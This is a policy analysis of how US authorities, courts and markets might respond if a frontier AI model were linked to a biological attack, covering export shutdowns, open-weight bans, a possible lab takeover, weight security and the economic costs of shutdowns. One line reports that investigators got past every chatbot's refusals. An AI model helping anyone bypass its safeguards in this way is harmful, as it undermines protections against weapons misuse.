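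The FBI would ask Harlow to preserve its records, hand over the suspect's account and stop its AI from answering questions about dangerous biology. Harlow would almost certainly agree to all of it within hours. According to the Cairo Review, cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised the decision on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and the response on the first day of an attack would probably be improvised too.

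The formal order would most likely be a letter from the Commerce Department to Harlow that evening, like the one that took Fable 5 offline but citing the rule on chemical and biological weapons. Its weakest legal claim is that answering a foreigner's question is an export. Harlow could lawfully keep serving Americans if it could check nationality, but its managers would probably switch the model off for everyone because the next attacker might be one of their customers.

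Nobody is likely to sue that day. A customer might sue within two weeks, as a legal software firm did in June, but Harlow would rather negotiate. A judge who received an urgent request on the first night would refuse it, because a few days of lost business would matter less than an attacker at large. The customer would also struggle to show that it was likely to win, because Congress exempted export orders from the usual review.

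### The first week

Officials would then turn to open-weight models. Nobody can recall the model on the suspect's laptop, so the most likely order would forbid Orton from publishing its successor. The Commerce Department could add this ban to its export rules within days by narrowing the exclusion for published software. It would also ask the websites that host the older model to take it down, and most would do so without an order.

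The ban is most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because a judge might treat it as a prior restraint, like the order against *The Progressive* in 1979. Orton would sue at once, perhaps joined by researchers who had planned to study the weights. Orton would have a better claim of irreparable harm than Harlow's customers, since courts generally treat the loss of a constitutional right as irreparable. The government would answer that the ban delays Orton by a few weeks, while nobody can undo a release. A judge would probably let the ban stand for two or three weeks and order a full hearing before it could continue.

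If Congress has renewed the Defense Production Act (DPA), health officials could use it in the same week to get priority access to computing power for tracking the outbreak. Few companies would challenge that in court.

### The first month

By now Congress would be holding hearings and someone would have leaked the chat logs. If the logs showed that Harlow's monitoring had flagged the suspect and nobody had acted, the President might decide he could not trust the company's managers. He would probably start by asking Harlow to accept a government supervisor voluntarily. Harlow might agree in return for an end to the export order, much as Intel gave up shares and was released from its obligations.

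If Harlow refused, the President could order a takeover and appoint Harlow's chief executive as the government's manager, as Truman did with the steel companies. The order would go to Harlow's directors and to the cloud companies that run its models. Harlow would sue within hours. The order's weakest point would be that no statute allows it, which is why Truman lost in 1952.

The injunction test would now favour the company much more than it had on the first day. Harlow would probably win on the law, and it could permanently lose researchers and the secrecy of its weights. The judge would also ask what a takeover would add when the model was already offline. The government would probably lose unless it had a specific answer, such as evidence that managers were deleting records. With such an answer, it might get temporary custody of certain servers, on condition that nobody copied the weights.

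Officials could improve their chances by relying on several statutes at once. The Pentagon used two against Anthropic and lost under one, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the Pentagon "only had to win once" to cause trouble for Anthropic and its customers.

### The first year

The trial judge in San Francisco issued her final ruling for Anthropic five months after her injunction. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) said the government would probably fight that ruling, though National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* later reported no further action in the case. At the same speed, a challenge Harlow filed in late May would get a final ruling around November, and appeals could continue into 2028.

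The most important order of the first year would probably be a law from Congress that applied to every developer of powerful models. It might require a licence to publish weights, or let officials appoint a conservator. Such a law would fix the main defect of a takeover. It would be most vulnerable in court if it singled out Harlow for punishment, limited publication or failed to provide compensation. Developers and their investors would sue on these grounds, and Harlow might bring a separate claim for its losses.

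A judge asked to suspend the law would find the balance of hardships less one-sided than in May, because the immediate danger would have passed and officials would have had months to write something narrower. Even a company that won its case might not get the order lifted at once. The Supreme Court said in *Winter* that even a final ruling against the Navy would not have justified a ban on the training, and that courts had milder remedies, such as declaring an act unlawful. A judge might declare an AI order illegal but give officials two months to replace it.

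The table separates precedent from inference at each stage.

| Step | What has happened before | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Harlow's model goes offline on the first day | Anthropic obeyed an export letter within hours in June 2026 | That officials would choose the weapons rule, and that Harlow would cut off Americans too |
| A judge leaves the shutdown in force | The Supreme Court and the D.C. Circuit put national security ahead of a plaintiff's losses | That judges would defer to health officials and the FBI as they do to the armed forces |
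| A judge briefly delays Orton's release | Courts held back the hydrogen-bomb article and 3D-printed gun files | That weights would get the same treatment, and for how long |
| A takeover fails in court | The Supreme Court ruled against Truman in 1952 | That judges would see the danger as over after a month |
| Congress legislates within a year | It passed laws on terrorism and pathogens after 2001 | What the law would say |

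### If few people die but many are afraid

Suppose instead that the release kills two people and 50,000 go to hospital fearing exposure. The Commerce Department could send the same letter on the first day, since the weapons rule does not require any deaths. Harlow would probably comply just as quickly, because its customers would be frightened too.

The government's case would weaken within days. Overcrowded hospitals are a public harm, but a judge would ask whether keeping the model offline relieved the overcrowding. Officials might say that the shutdown reassured people, but judges owe them little deference on questions of public mood. The ban on Orton's release would probably fail at the first full hearing, unless officials had evidence that the new model was dangerous. I would not expect a takeover order. The most likely result is that Harlow restricts its model voluntarily and no court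 issues a ruling.

### If the AI link proves false

In another version, 200 people die, but Harlow's model had nothing to do with the attack. In July, investigators discover that the chat history belonged to the suspect's roommate, a biology student.

Harlow could go back to court with the new evidence, and the government would have no good argument left for the shutdown. But the June letter to Anthropic had no end date, and officials who had publicly blamed Harlow might be slow to admit their mistake. If they had acted honestly, Harlow would find it hard to get compensation for its two months offline. It could at least turn the model back on, and Orton could publish its weights late. A takeover would do more lasting damage, because researchers who had resigned might not return and nobody could prove that every copy of the weights was gone.

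Perhaps more likely, the link would prove only partly true, because the suspect had relied on the open-weight model and asked Harlow's model only a few harmless questions. Shutting Harlow down would then have done nothing to prevent a similar attack.

### Running a seized laboratory

If Harlow consented to a takeover, or lost in court, officials would have to secure the weights, control the computers and keep enough staff to run both. Copies of the weights would exist wherever the model ran, in backups, and on the machines where researchers test new versions. Probably only Harlow's engineers would know where all of them were. Before announcing anything, officials would need those engineers to freeze access, list every copy and replace the keys.

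Government custody could make the weights safer from foreign spies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND report that found companies may be unable to protect their weights from well-resourced states without government help. But each official given access would be another person who could leak them.

The computers running the models would mostly belong to other firms. Officials would need a separate order for each cloud company, and other customers might be using the same buildings. An American order might not bind the operator of a data centre abroad. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI, since Amazon alerted officials to the weakness in Fable 5. A willing cloud company could cut off a model in minutes, but one that feared lawsuits from its customers would wait for a written order.

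The staff would be the hardest to keep. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour, and the DPA's power to put government contracts first excludes contracts of employment. California law lets most employees leave immediately for a competitor. If officials classified the work, researchers would need security clearances, which often take months and are open only to US citizens, with rare exceptions. Many researchers at frontier AI companies are in the country on temporary visas, so strictly enforcing the clearance requirement could exclude people the government needed.

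How much this matters depends on how much such a company relies on particular people. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a blogger who spent several years on the technical side of a frontier AI company, thinks it relies on them almost entirely. Unlike steelmaking, building the next frontier model has no reliable recipe. Researchers make expensive decisions on intuition, and much of what they know is not in any file that officials could seize. The most valuable researchers are already rich and often joined out of conviction, so higher pay might not keep them.

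In the essay's scenario, a government forces Anthropic to produce a version of Claude that refuses fewer requests. The staff deliver it, but take twice as long as usual. Three or four important people leave within a month, probably starting with senior safety researchers, and their departures disrupt other teams. Investors and customers then lose confidence. The government guarantees the company's computing bills in exchange for board seats, and ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind its rivals.

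This is a thought experiment by one insider, and the evidence for it is thin. The best example is Meta, which hired leading researchers for tens of millions of dollars each and still hadn't caught up when jhallard wrote in early 2026. That suggests a good team is hard to assemble, but it doesn't show how quickly an existing team would fall apart under new managers. The seizures of steel mills and coal mines don't show this either, because the mills and mines kept working under their old managers.

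The essay also gives the best argument for the opposite view, that a determined and patient government could eventually take over a laboratory without wrecking it. AI companies are trying to automate their own research. A company that depends on 15 executives and a largely automated process would be much easier to control than one that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, which can resist pressure. Governments also have long experience of pressuring executives.

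I think the disagreement matters less after an attack than it first appears, because the government would need to stop or restrict the model, secure the weights and preserve the records, not keep Harlow ahead of its rivals. A few dozen cooperative engineers could probably do that for two months. Many of Harlow's researchers might stay to help, since they would be adding safeguards, while the researchers who left first in the essay objected to removing them. But if officials wanted Harlow to keep producing frontier models for years, its staff could defeat the plan by resigning.

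Even a short takeover would need some organisation. *Safety Features* proposes that a government AI project give technical staff a protected way to report dangers, let staff and leaders call an emergency pause, and set up a board with legal power over new training runs. It suggests modelling urgent reports on a US intelligence alert system from 1959, which cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. A government that seized Harlow in a hurry would have none of this ready. It would do better to send a small team to work beside Harlow's engineers and leave the company in charge of everything else.

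### What a shutdown would cost the response

Withdrawing a model from all users would also take it away from the people responding to the outbreak. The Center for Global Security Research's summary of a biosecurity workshop (2026) says AI can help to detect an attack, trace it and develop treatments quickly. The Pentagon's plan for deterring biological attacks relies on AI to help identify attackers, according to DVIDS's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout*. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) says federal agencies need access to advanced commercial models to understand what the models can do.

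These are more hopes than measured results. According to the same workshop summary, the technologies are largely available but not yet built into a working defence. In 2027 the loss of one model might not delay a treatment much, since researchers could switch to another. The loss would hinder investigators more, because they would need to test Harlow's own model.

A shutdown could also weaken defences against hackers. Some organisations use frontier models to find and fix flaws in their software. They would lose their best tool, as users of Claude Mythos 5 did in June, while criminals could keep using open-weight models. A hospital system full of patients would be an obvious target for extortion.

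### Narrower orders

Officials could limit most of this damage by restricting some users, one capability or one model. Each option leaves a gap.

| Order | Who loses access | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Close identified accounts | The suspect and known associates | Imitators nobody has identified |
| Block one capability | Anyone who asks about dangerous biology, except approved laboratories | People who get past the filter |
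| Serve only verified users | The general public | A verified user with bad intentions |
| Withdraw one model | Everyone who uses that model | People who switch to another model with the same ability |

A narrower order would also be easier to defend in court. In her March ruling against the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin wrote that if officials were worried about the chain of command, they "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026)). Not every court will insist on a narrower measure, but officials can't know in advance whether theirs will. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, and the D.C. Circuit upheld his decision in September, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

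The argument for a broad order is strongest in the first few days. GAO's investigators got past the refusals of every chatbot they tested, so a filter that had failed once would not stop a determined imitator. The Belfer Center warns that weak rules could permit catastrophic misuse and that excessive ones could slow medical research. An order that changed over time could reduce both risks.

On the first day, officials could have Harlow cut off public access to the model but keep it running for investigators, hospitals and approved laboratories. After about a week, outside experts could test a stronger biology filter, and if it worked, Harlow could restore public access to everything else. The order should expire after two weeks unless officials showed a judge new evidence that the model had helped the attacker.

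## The economic cost: the 2001 air traffic shutdown and an AI shutdown compared

Switching off every US-hosted frontier model for two weeks would probably cost $4–27 billion in lost work. Switching off one company's best model for 18 days might cost a tenth of that. Both figures are rough because they depend on guesses about how much work customers could move elsewhere. The closest American precedent is the closure of US airspace on 11 September 2001, when the government stopped a whole industry in a morning and Congress passed a relief law within days. Airlines lost far more from passengers' fear of flying than from the closure.

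### Two days without flights

Accounts differ on when the closure began. AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was ‘Organized Mayhem’* (2001) reported that the Department of Transportation gave the order at 9:25 a.m. AIN (2007) corrected this, noting that New York controllers had already stopped all traffic in their airspace at 9:06. National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021) dates the full shutdown to shortly after the third plane hit the Pentagon at 9:37. Officials had written detailed procedures for such a closure decades earlier, but the people in charge that morning probably didn't know of them and improvised.

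Air traffic controllers could improvise safely in 2001 because nobody doubted the Federal Aviation Administration's authority over US airspace. They got about 4,300 aircraft on the ground, most of them within two hours. No agency has comparable authority over AI models.

Airlines began flying again on 13 September. FlightGlobal reported that airports reopened as they met new security rules, while foreign airlines stayed barred until they also met the rules. According to IATA, the airlines' trade association, US airports handled 38,047 flights on 10 September, 252 commercial flights on the 12th and 34,743 flights on the 18th.

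GAO's *Financial Management* (2001) put the airlines' losses from the attacks at $5 billion or more by the end of the year. A rough calculation suggests that the airspace closure caused only a small part of this. US passenger airlines took in $105.3 billion in 2000, or about $290 million a day. If the closure and the slow restart cost them two to four days' revenue, they lost $0.6–1.2 billion in sales, which is 12–23% of GAO's figure. Most of the rest was lost because fewer people chose to fly.

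Fear of flying also outlasted the shutdown. The economists Harumi Ito and Darin Lee estimated in 2005 that the attacks cut demand for air travel by more than 30% at first, and that a drop of about 7.4% persisted. Midway Airlines, a small carrier that was already bankrupt, stopped flying before the drop in demand could affect it. PBS (2001) reported the day after the attacks that Midway had cancelled all its flights and laid off 1,700 people.

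After a CBR incident, some customers would similarly abandon a suspect developer without any government order. Only the loss beyond that is a cost of the order. A company suing for compensation would attribute its entire loss to the order, while the government would attribute it to the attack.

### The relief law

Congress avoided that argument in 2001 by paying for both kinds of loss. President Bush signed the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act on 22 September. According to the Department of Transportation's rule, the Act compensated airlines for direct losses from the ground stop and for further losses they incurred up to 31 December because of the attacks. Congress provided $5 billion in grants and divided most of it by a formula, and GAO warned that some airlines would therefore lose more than they received.

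The Act also offered $10 billion in loan guarantees. The board that ran the programme approved only about $1.6 billion and usually took rights to buy shares in return. A year later, a senator told the airlines at a U.S. Senate hearing that "many people have wanted that and not many have gotten it".

The last part of the Act created a compensation fund that eventually paid about $7 billion to the injured and the families of the dead. Most people who accepted the money gave up the right to sue the airlines, and Congress limited the airlines' liability to their insurance cover.

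An AI company might value a similar fund more than any grant, since courts would probably deny it compensation for a shutdown while victims' families could sue it for years. But Congress would have less reason to be generous than it had with the airlines, which were short of cash in 2001. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September 2026. If leaked chat logs showed that its model had helped a murderer, few members of Congress would want to vote to limit its liability.

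### What the companies earn, and what Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its first share prospectus on 26 October 2026. OpenAI has delayed its listing until 2027, so it has no prospectus yet. According to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, Anthropic's prospectus lists the February ban on federal use, the Pentagon's designation and the June export order, and warns that similar actions could happen again. It also warns that such measures could do "significant reputational harm" whatever their outcome. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so an official who wants to hurt the company financially has to scare off its other customers.

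The estimate starts from the daily revenue of the two largest independent developers.

| Company | Latest figure | Revenue per day | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 | $184 million | From its amended prospectus; quarterly figures are normally unaudited |
| OpenAI | $10 billion in the same quarter | $109 million | Unaudited, from an unnamed source |
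| OpenAI | About $50 billion a year at the end of November | $137 million | Unaudited, from press reports |

The Anthropic figure comes from The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The two OpenAI figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). In September, some reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue near $70 billion. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) attributes part of the difference to accounting.

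OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues cannot be added together exactly because the companies count sales differently. A Russian article, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), explains that Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners in full, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. Google does not report Gemini's sales separately, so the estimate below includes a guessed allowance for Google and the smaller developers of up to half the two companies' combined revenue.

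Revenue also leaves out most users, because they don't pay. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI told investors about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies more than a billion people use it for free. Businesses are harder to count. The Census Bureau's survey found about 18% of US firms using AI at the end of 2025, and the share has probably grown since. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 over 12 months, up from about 950 a year earlier.

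### One company's top model for 18 days

The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 lasted about this long and seems to have cost Anthropic little. The company was earning about $127 million a day that quarter, mostly from models that stayed online. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5*, subscribers were due to get the new model at no extra cost until 22 June, so Anthropic lost hardly any subscription income in the first ten days.

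The best published estimate of the damage is from the forecasting company FutureSearch, whose *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compared its forecasts from before and after the order. The median forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion. The estimated chance of a stock market listing before late May 2027 fell from about 88% to 78%, and the pessimistic valuation fell from $750 billion to $627 billion. After the government lifted the order, about half to three quarters of the downside damage disappeared from the forecasts. These estimates come from one forecaster's model, but Anthropic did list in November, earlier than the model's median date.

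The same order would cost more now, because Anthropic is larger and customers would have had longer to build on the model. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $3.3 billion of revenue in 18 days. Suppose its top model brings in between 25% and 60% of that. According to FutureSearch, Fable 5 launched at twice the price of the older Opus model for the same amount of output. If every customer moved to a model at half the price and used it just as much, Anthropic would lose about $0.4 billion at the low end of that range. At the high end, if a third of customers went to rivals instead, it would lose about $1.3 billion. Most of this would not be a loss to the economy, since customers would keep what they saved and rivals would gain sales.

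The economic loss is the value lost when customers do work worse or not at all. If they get work worth $2–5 for every dollar they spend on the model, and a substitute is 10–25% less useful, they would lose $0.2–2.5 billion over 18 days. Engineers would also spend time moving systems to another model. If each of Anthropic's 11,900 large customers needed 100 hours of this work at $100 an hour, that would add $0.12 billion, for a total of $0.3–2.6 billion.

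### Every US hosted frontier model for 14 days

If the government ordered all developers to switch everything off, customers could not move to an American rival. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose $4.1–4.5 billion of revenue in 14 days, and adding the allowance for other developers raises the upper figure to $6.7 billion. If the companies refused to give refunds, subscribers would bear part of that loss instead.

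Customers could still use open-weight models, hire help or postpone the work. If they recovered between a fifth and a half of the work's value by doing so, and the work was again worth $2–5 for each dollar they paid for the models, the loss would be $4–27 billion. This includes the developers' lost revenue, because customers would have paid for the models out of the value of the work.

Estimating the loss from working time gives a figure inside that range. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming estimated from an August 2025 survey that generative AI was saving US workers about 1.6% of their hours. American employers spend roughly $16 trillion a year on pay and benefits, so 1.6% of two weeks' pay and benefits is about $10 billion. This method includes people who use chatbots for free. If the time saved has doubled since the survey, the loss would be about $20 billion.

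Estimates for cloud outages suggest a ceiling on the cost of an AI shutdown. In 2018 Lloyd's, the London insurance market, and the risk modeller AIR estimated that losing a leading cloud provider for three to six days would cost American businesses about $7–15 billion. At that daily rate, a 14-day outage would cost around $33 billion. A cloud failure also takes down websites and databases, which would keep working if only AI models were offline, but companies depend more on cloud services now than they did in 2018.

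The closest thing to an experiment happened in Italy in 2023, when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks after the data protection regulator raised privacy objections. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first found that Italian programmers' output roughly halved for two working days and then recovered. In their later analysis, experienced programmers did worse on routine tasks, while beginners briefly produced more and better code. Many Italians got around the block by disguising their location, which would not help if the developer had switched off the model itself. Programmers also rely on AI much more now than they did in 2023.

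### Share prices and loans for data centres

Investors' paper losses would exceed the value of the work customers lost, but the two should not be added together because they are different kinds of loss. A fall in share prices leaves data centres intact, but it harms the wider economy if shareholders spend less or companies can no longer borrow.

After the June order, FutureSearch lowered its pessimistic valuation of Anthropic by 16% and left its median roughly unchanged. Applying those changes to the company's December value of about $2.2 trillion suggests that shutting down one model would cause a paper loss of between zero and $360 billion.

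Shutting down the whole industry would also hurt chipmakers and cloud companies. US shares fell by almost 12% in the first week of trading after 9/11 and recovered within about a month. If companies with a combined value of $20 trillion fell by 5–10%, investors would lose $1–2 trillion on paper. Economists often assume that households cut their annual spending by about three cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. Consumer spending would then fall by $30–60 billion if share prices stayed down for a year, but by only a few billion if they recovered within a month.

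Even the direction of the market can be hard to attribute to one company. When Anthropic began trading on 19 November, the Nasdaq rose as much as 1.9% in the morning, which NBC put down to relief about AI shares. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported the next day that US indexes had nonetheless hit seven-month lows.

Debt is a more serious danger because the developers must keep paying for computing power whether or not anyone uses it. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases. The part due within 12 months comes to about $191 million a day, slightly more than the company earns. Even so, it has enough cash to get through a 14-day shutdown easily.

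A longer shutdown could hurt Anthropic's suppliers. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $86 billion to rent chips from two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Firms like these usually borrow against such contracts. If lenders began to doubt that Anthropic could keep paying, they might charge data-centre builders more or stop lending to them. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns it could default under its financing agreements if growth disappoints.

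### Investment, growth and foreign customers

The economic damage from a lasting fall in investment would depend partly on how much of US growth comes from AI, and economists disagree about that. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that AI-related investment contributed 39% of growth in the first nine months of that year. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth in 2025.

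Much of the disagreement comes from imports. When an American company buys a server made in Taiwan, the purchase counts as investment, but statisticians subtract the import from GDP. Furman added that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower and other industries would have grown faster. He guessed that this growth might have made up about half of the difference.

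Imports also limit how much a shutdown would reduce GDP. If companies cancelled $100 billion of data-centre construction and 30–70% of the money would have gone to American suppliers, GDP would fall by $30–70 billion before any offsetting growth in other industries. But a two-week shutdown would probably cancel very little construction, because building schedules run for years. Investors would be more likely to pull out if they expected a second shutdown order, or if Congress followed the first with a licensing law whose requirements were still unclear.

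Foreign customers have more reason to leave permanently. The June order explicitly targeted them, and a hospital in Germany might decide that a model Washington can switch off is too risky to rely on. There is no good measure of how many left after June. If a third of the two developers' sales are abroad, and those sales fell by 7.4%, the drop Ito and Lee found in air travel, the developers would lose about $2.9 billion a year combined, including $1.7 billion for Anthropic.

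### The estimates together

| Loss | One company's top model, 18 days | All US hosted frontier models, 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' revenue | $0.4–1.3 billion, mostly a gain to customers and rivals | $4–7 billion |
| Work lost by customers | $0.3–2.6 billion | $4–27 billion, including the revenue above |
| Share prices, on paper | $0–360 billion | $1–2 trillion |
| Foreign sales lost for good | $0–1.7 billion a year | About $3 billion a year |
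| Cancelled investment | Probably none | $30–70 billion of GDP for every $100 billion cancelled |

An official could compare the value of the lost work with the number of deaths a shutdown might prevent. US transport regulators value preventing one death at about $14 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that standard, shutting down all frontier models would have to prevent roughly 300 to 1,900 deaths to be worth its cost, and shutting down one model would have to prevent roughly 20 to 190. If officials saw only a one in ten chance that the order would stop another attack, that attack would have to be one that would kill ten times as many people. After a mass panic in which few people died, shutting down all frontier models would be very hard to defend on these figures unless officials had good evidence that a worse attack was coming.

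### What would change the cost

The economic cost of a shutdown depends most on whether substitutes are available. An order that leaves older models running, as the June order did, costs much less than one that stops everything. Advance warning also reduces the cost. Even a day's notice would let a bank switch its software to another model before the first one stopped working, but it would also give imitators a day to use the first model.

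The loss could be much larger if automated agents had taken over work that staff no longer knew how to do by hand. A person who loses a chatbot can still write her own emails, but a hospital whose agents sort test results overnight might not notice for hours that the sorting had stopped. A bank might have nobody free to approve the payments its agents used to check.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in outages, estimated that the failure cost the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, with health care and banking among the worst hit. Most of the companies restored their systems within days. An AI shutdown that broke as many essential systems could add a similar amount to the shutdown's estimated cost in its first day or two, and more if engineers had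 to rebuild those systems around a different model. Even a cheap AI service could cause large losses if an essential process depended on it, just as a shortage of cheap chips disrupted car production during the Nexperia dispute.

The developers depend on their own models as well. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. If an order also stopped the company's engineers from using the model, they would take longer to build the stronger filter that officials were waiting for, and each extra day would add to the economic cost. Officials could avoid much of that cost by extending the exemptions for hospitals and investigators to the engineers and to payment systems with no working substitute.
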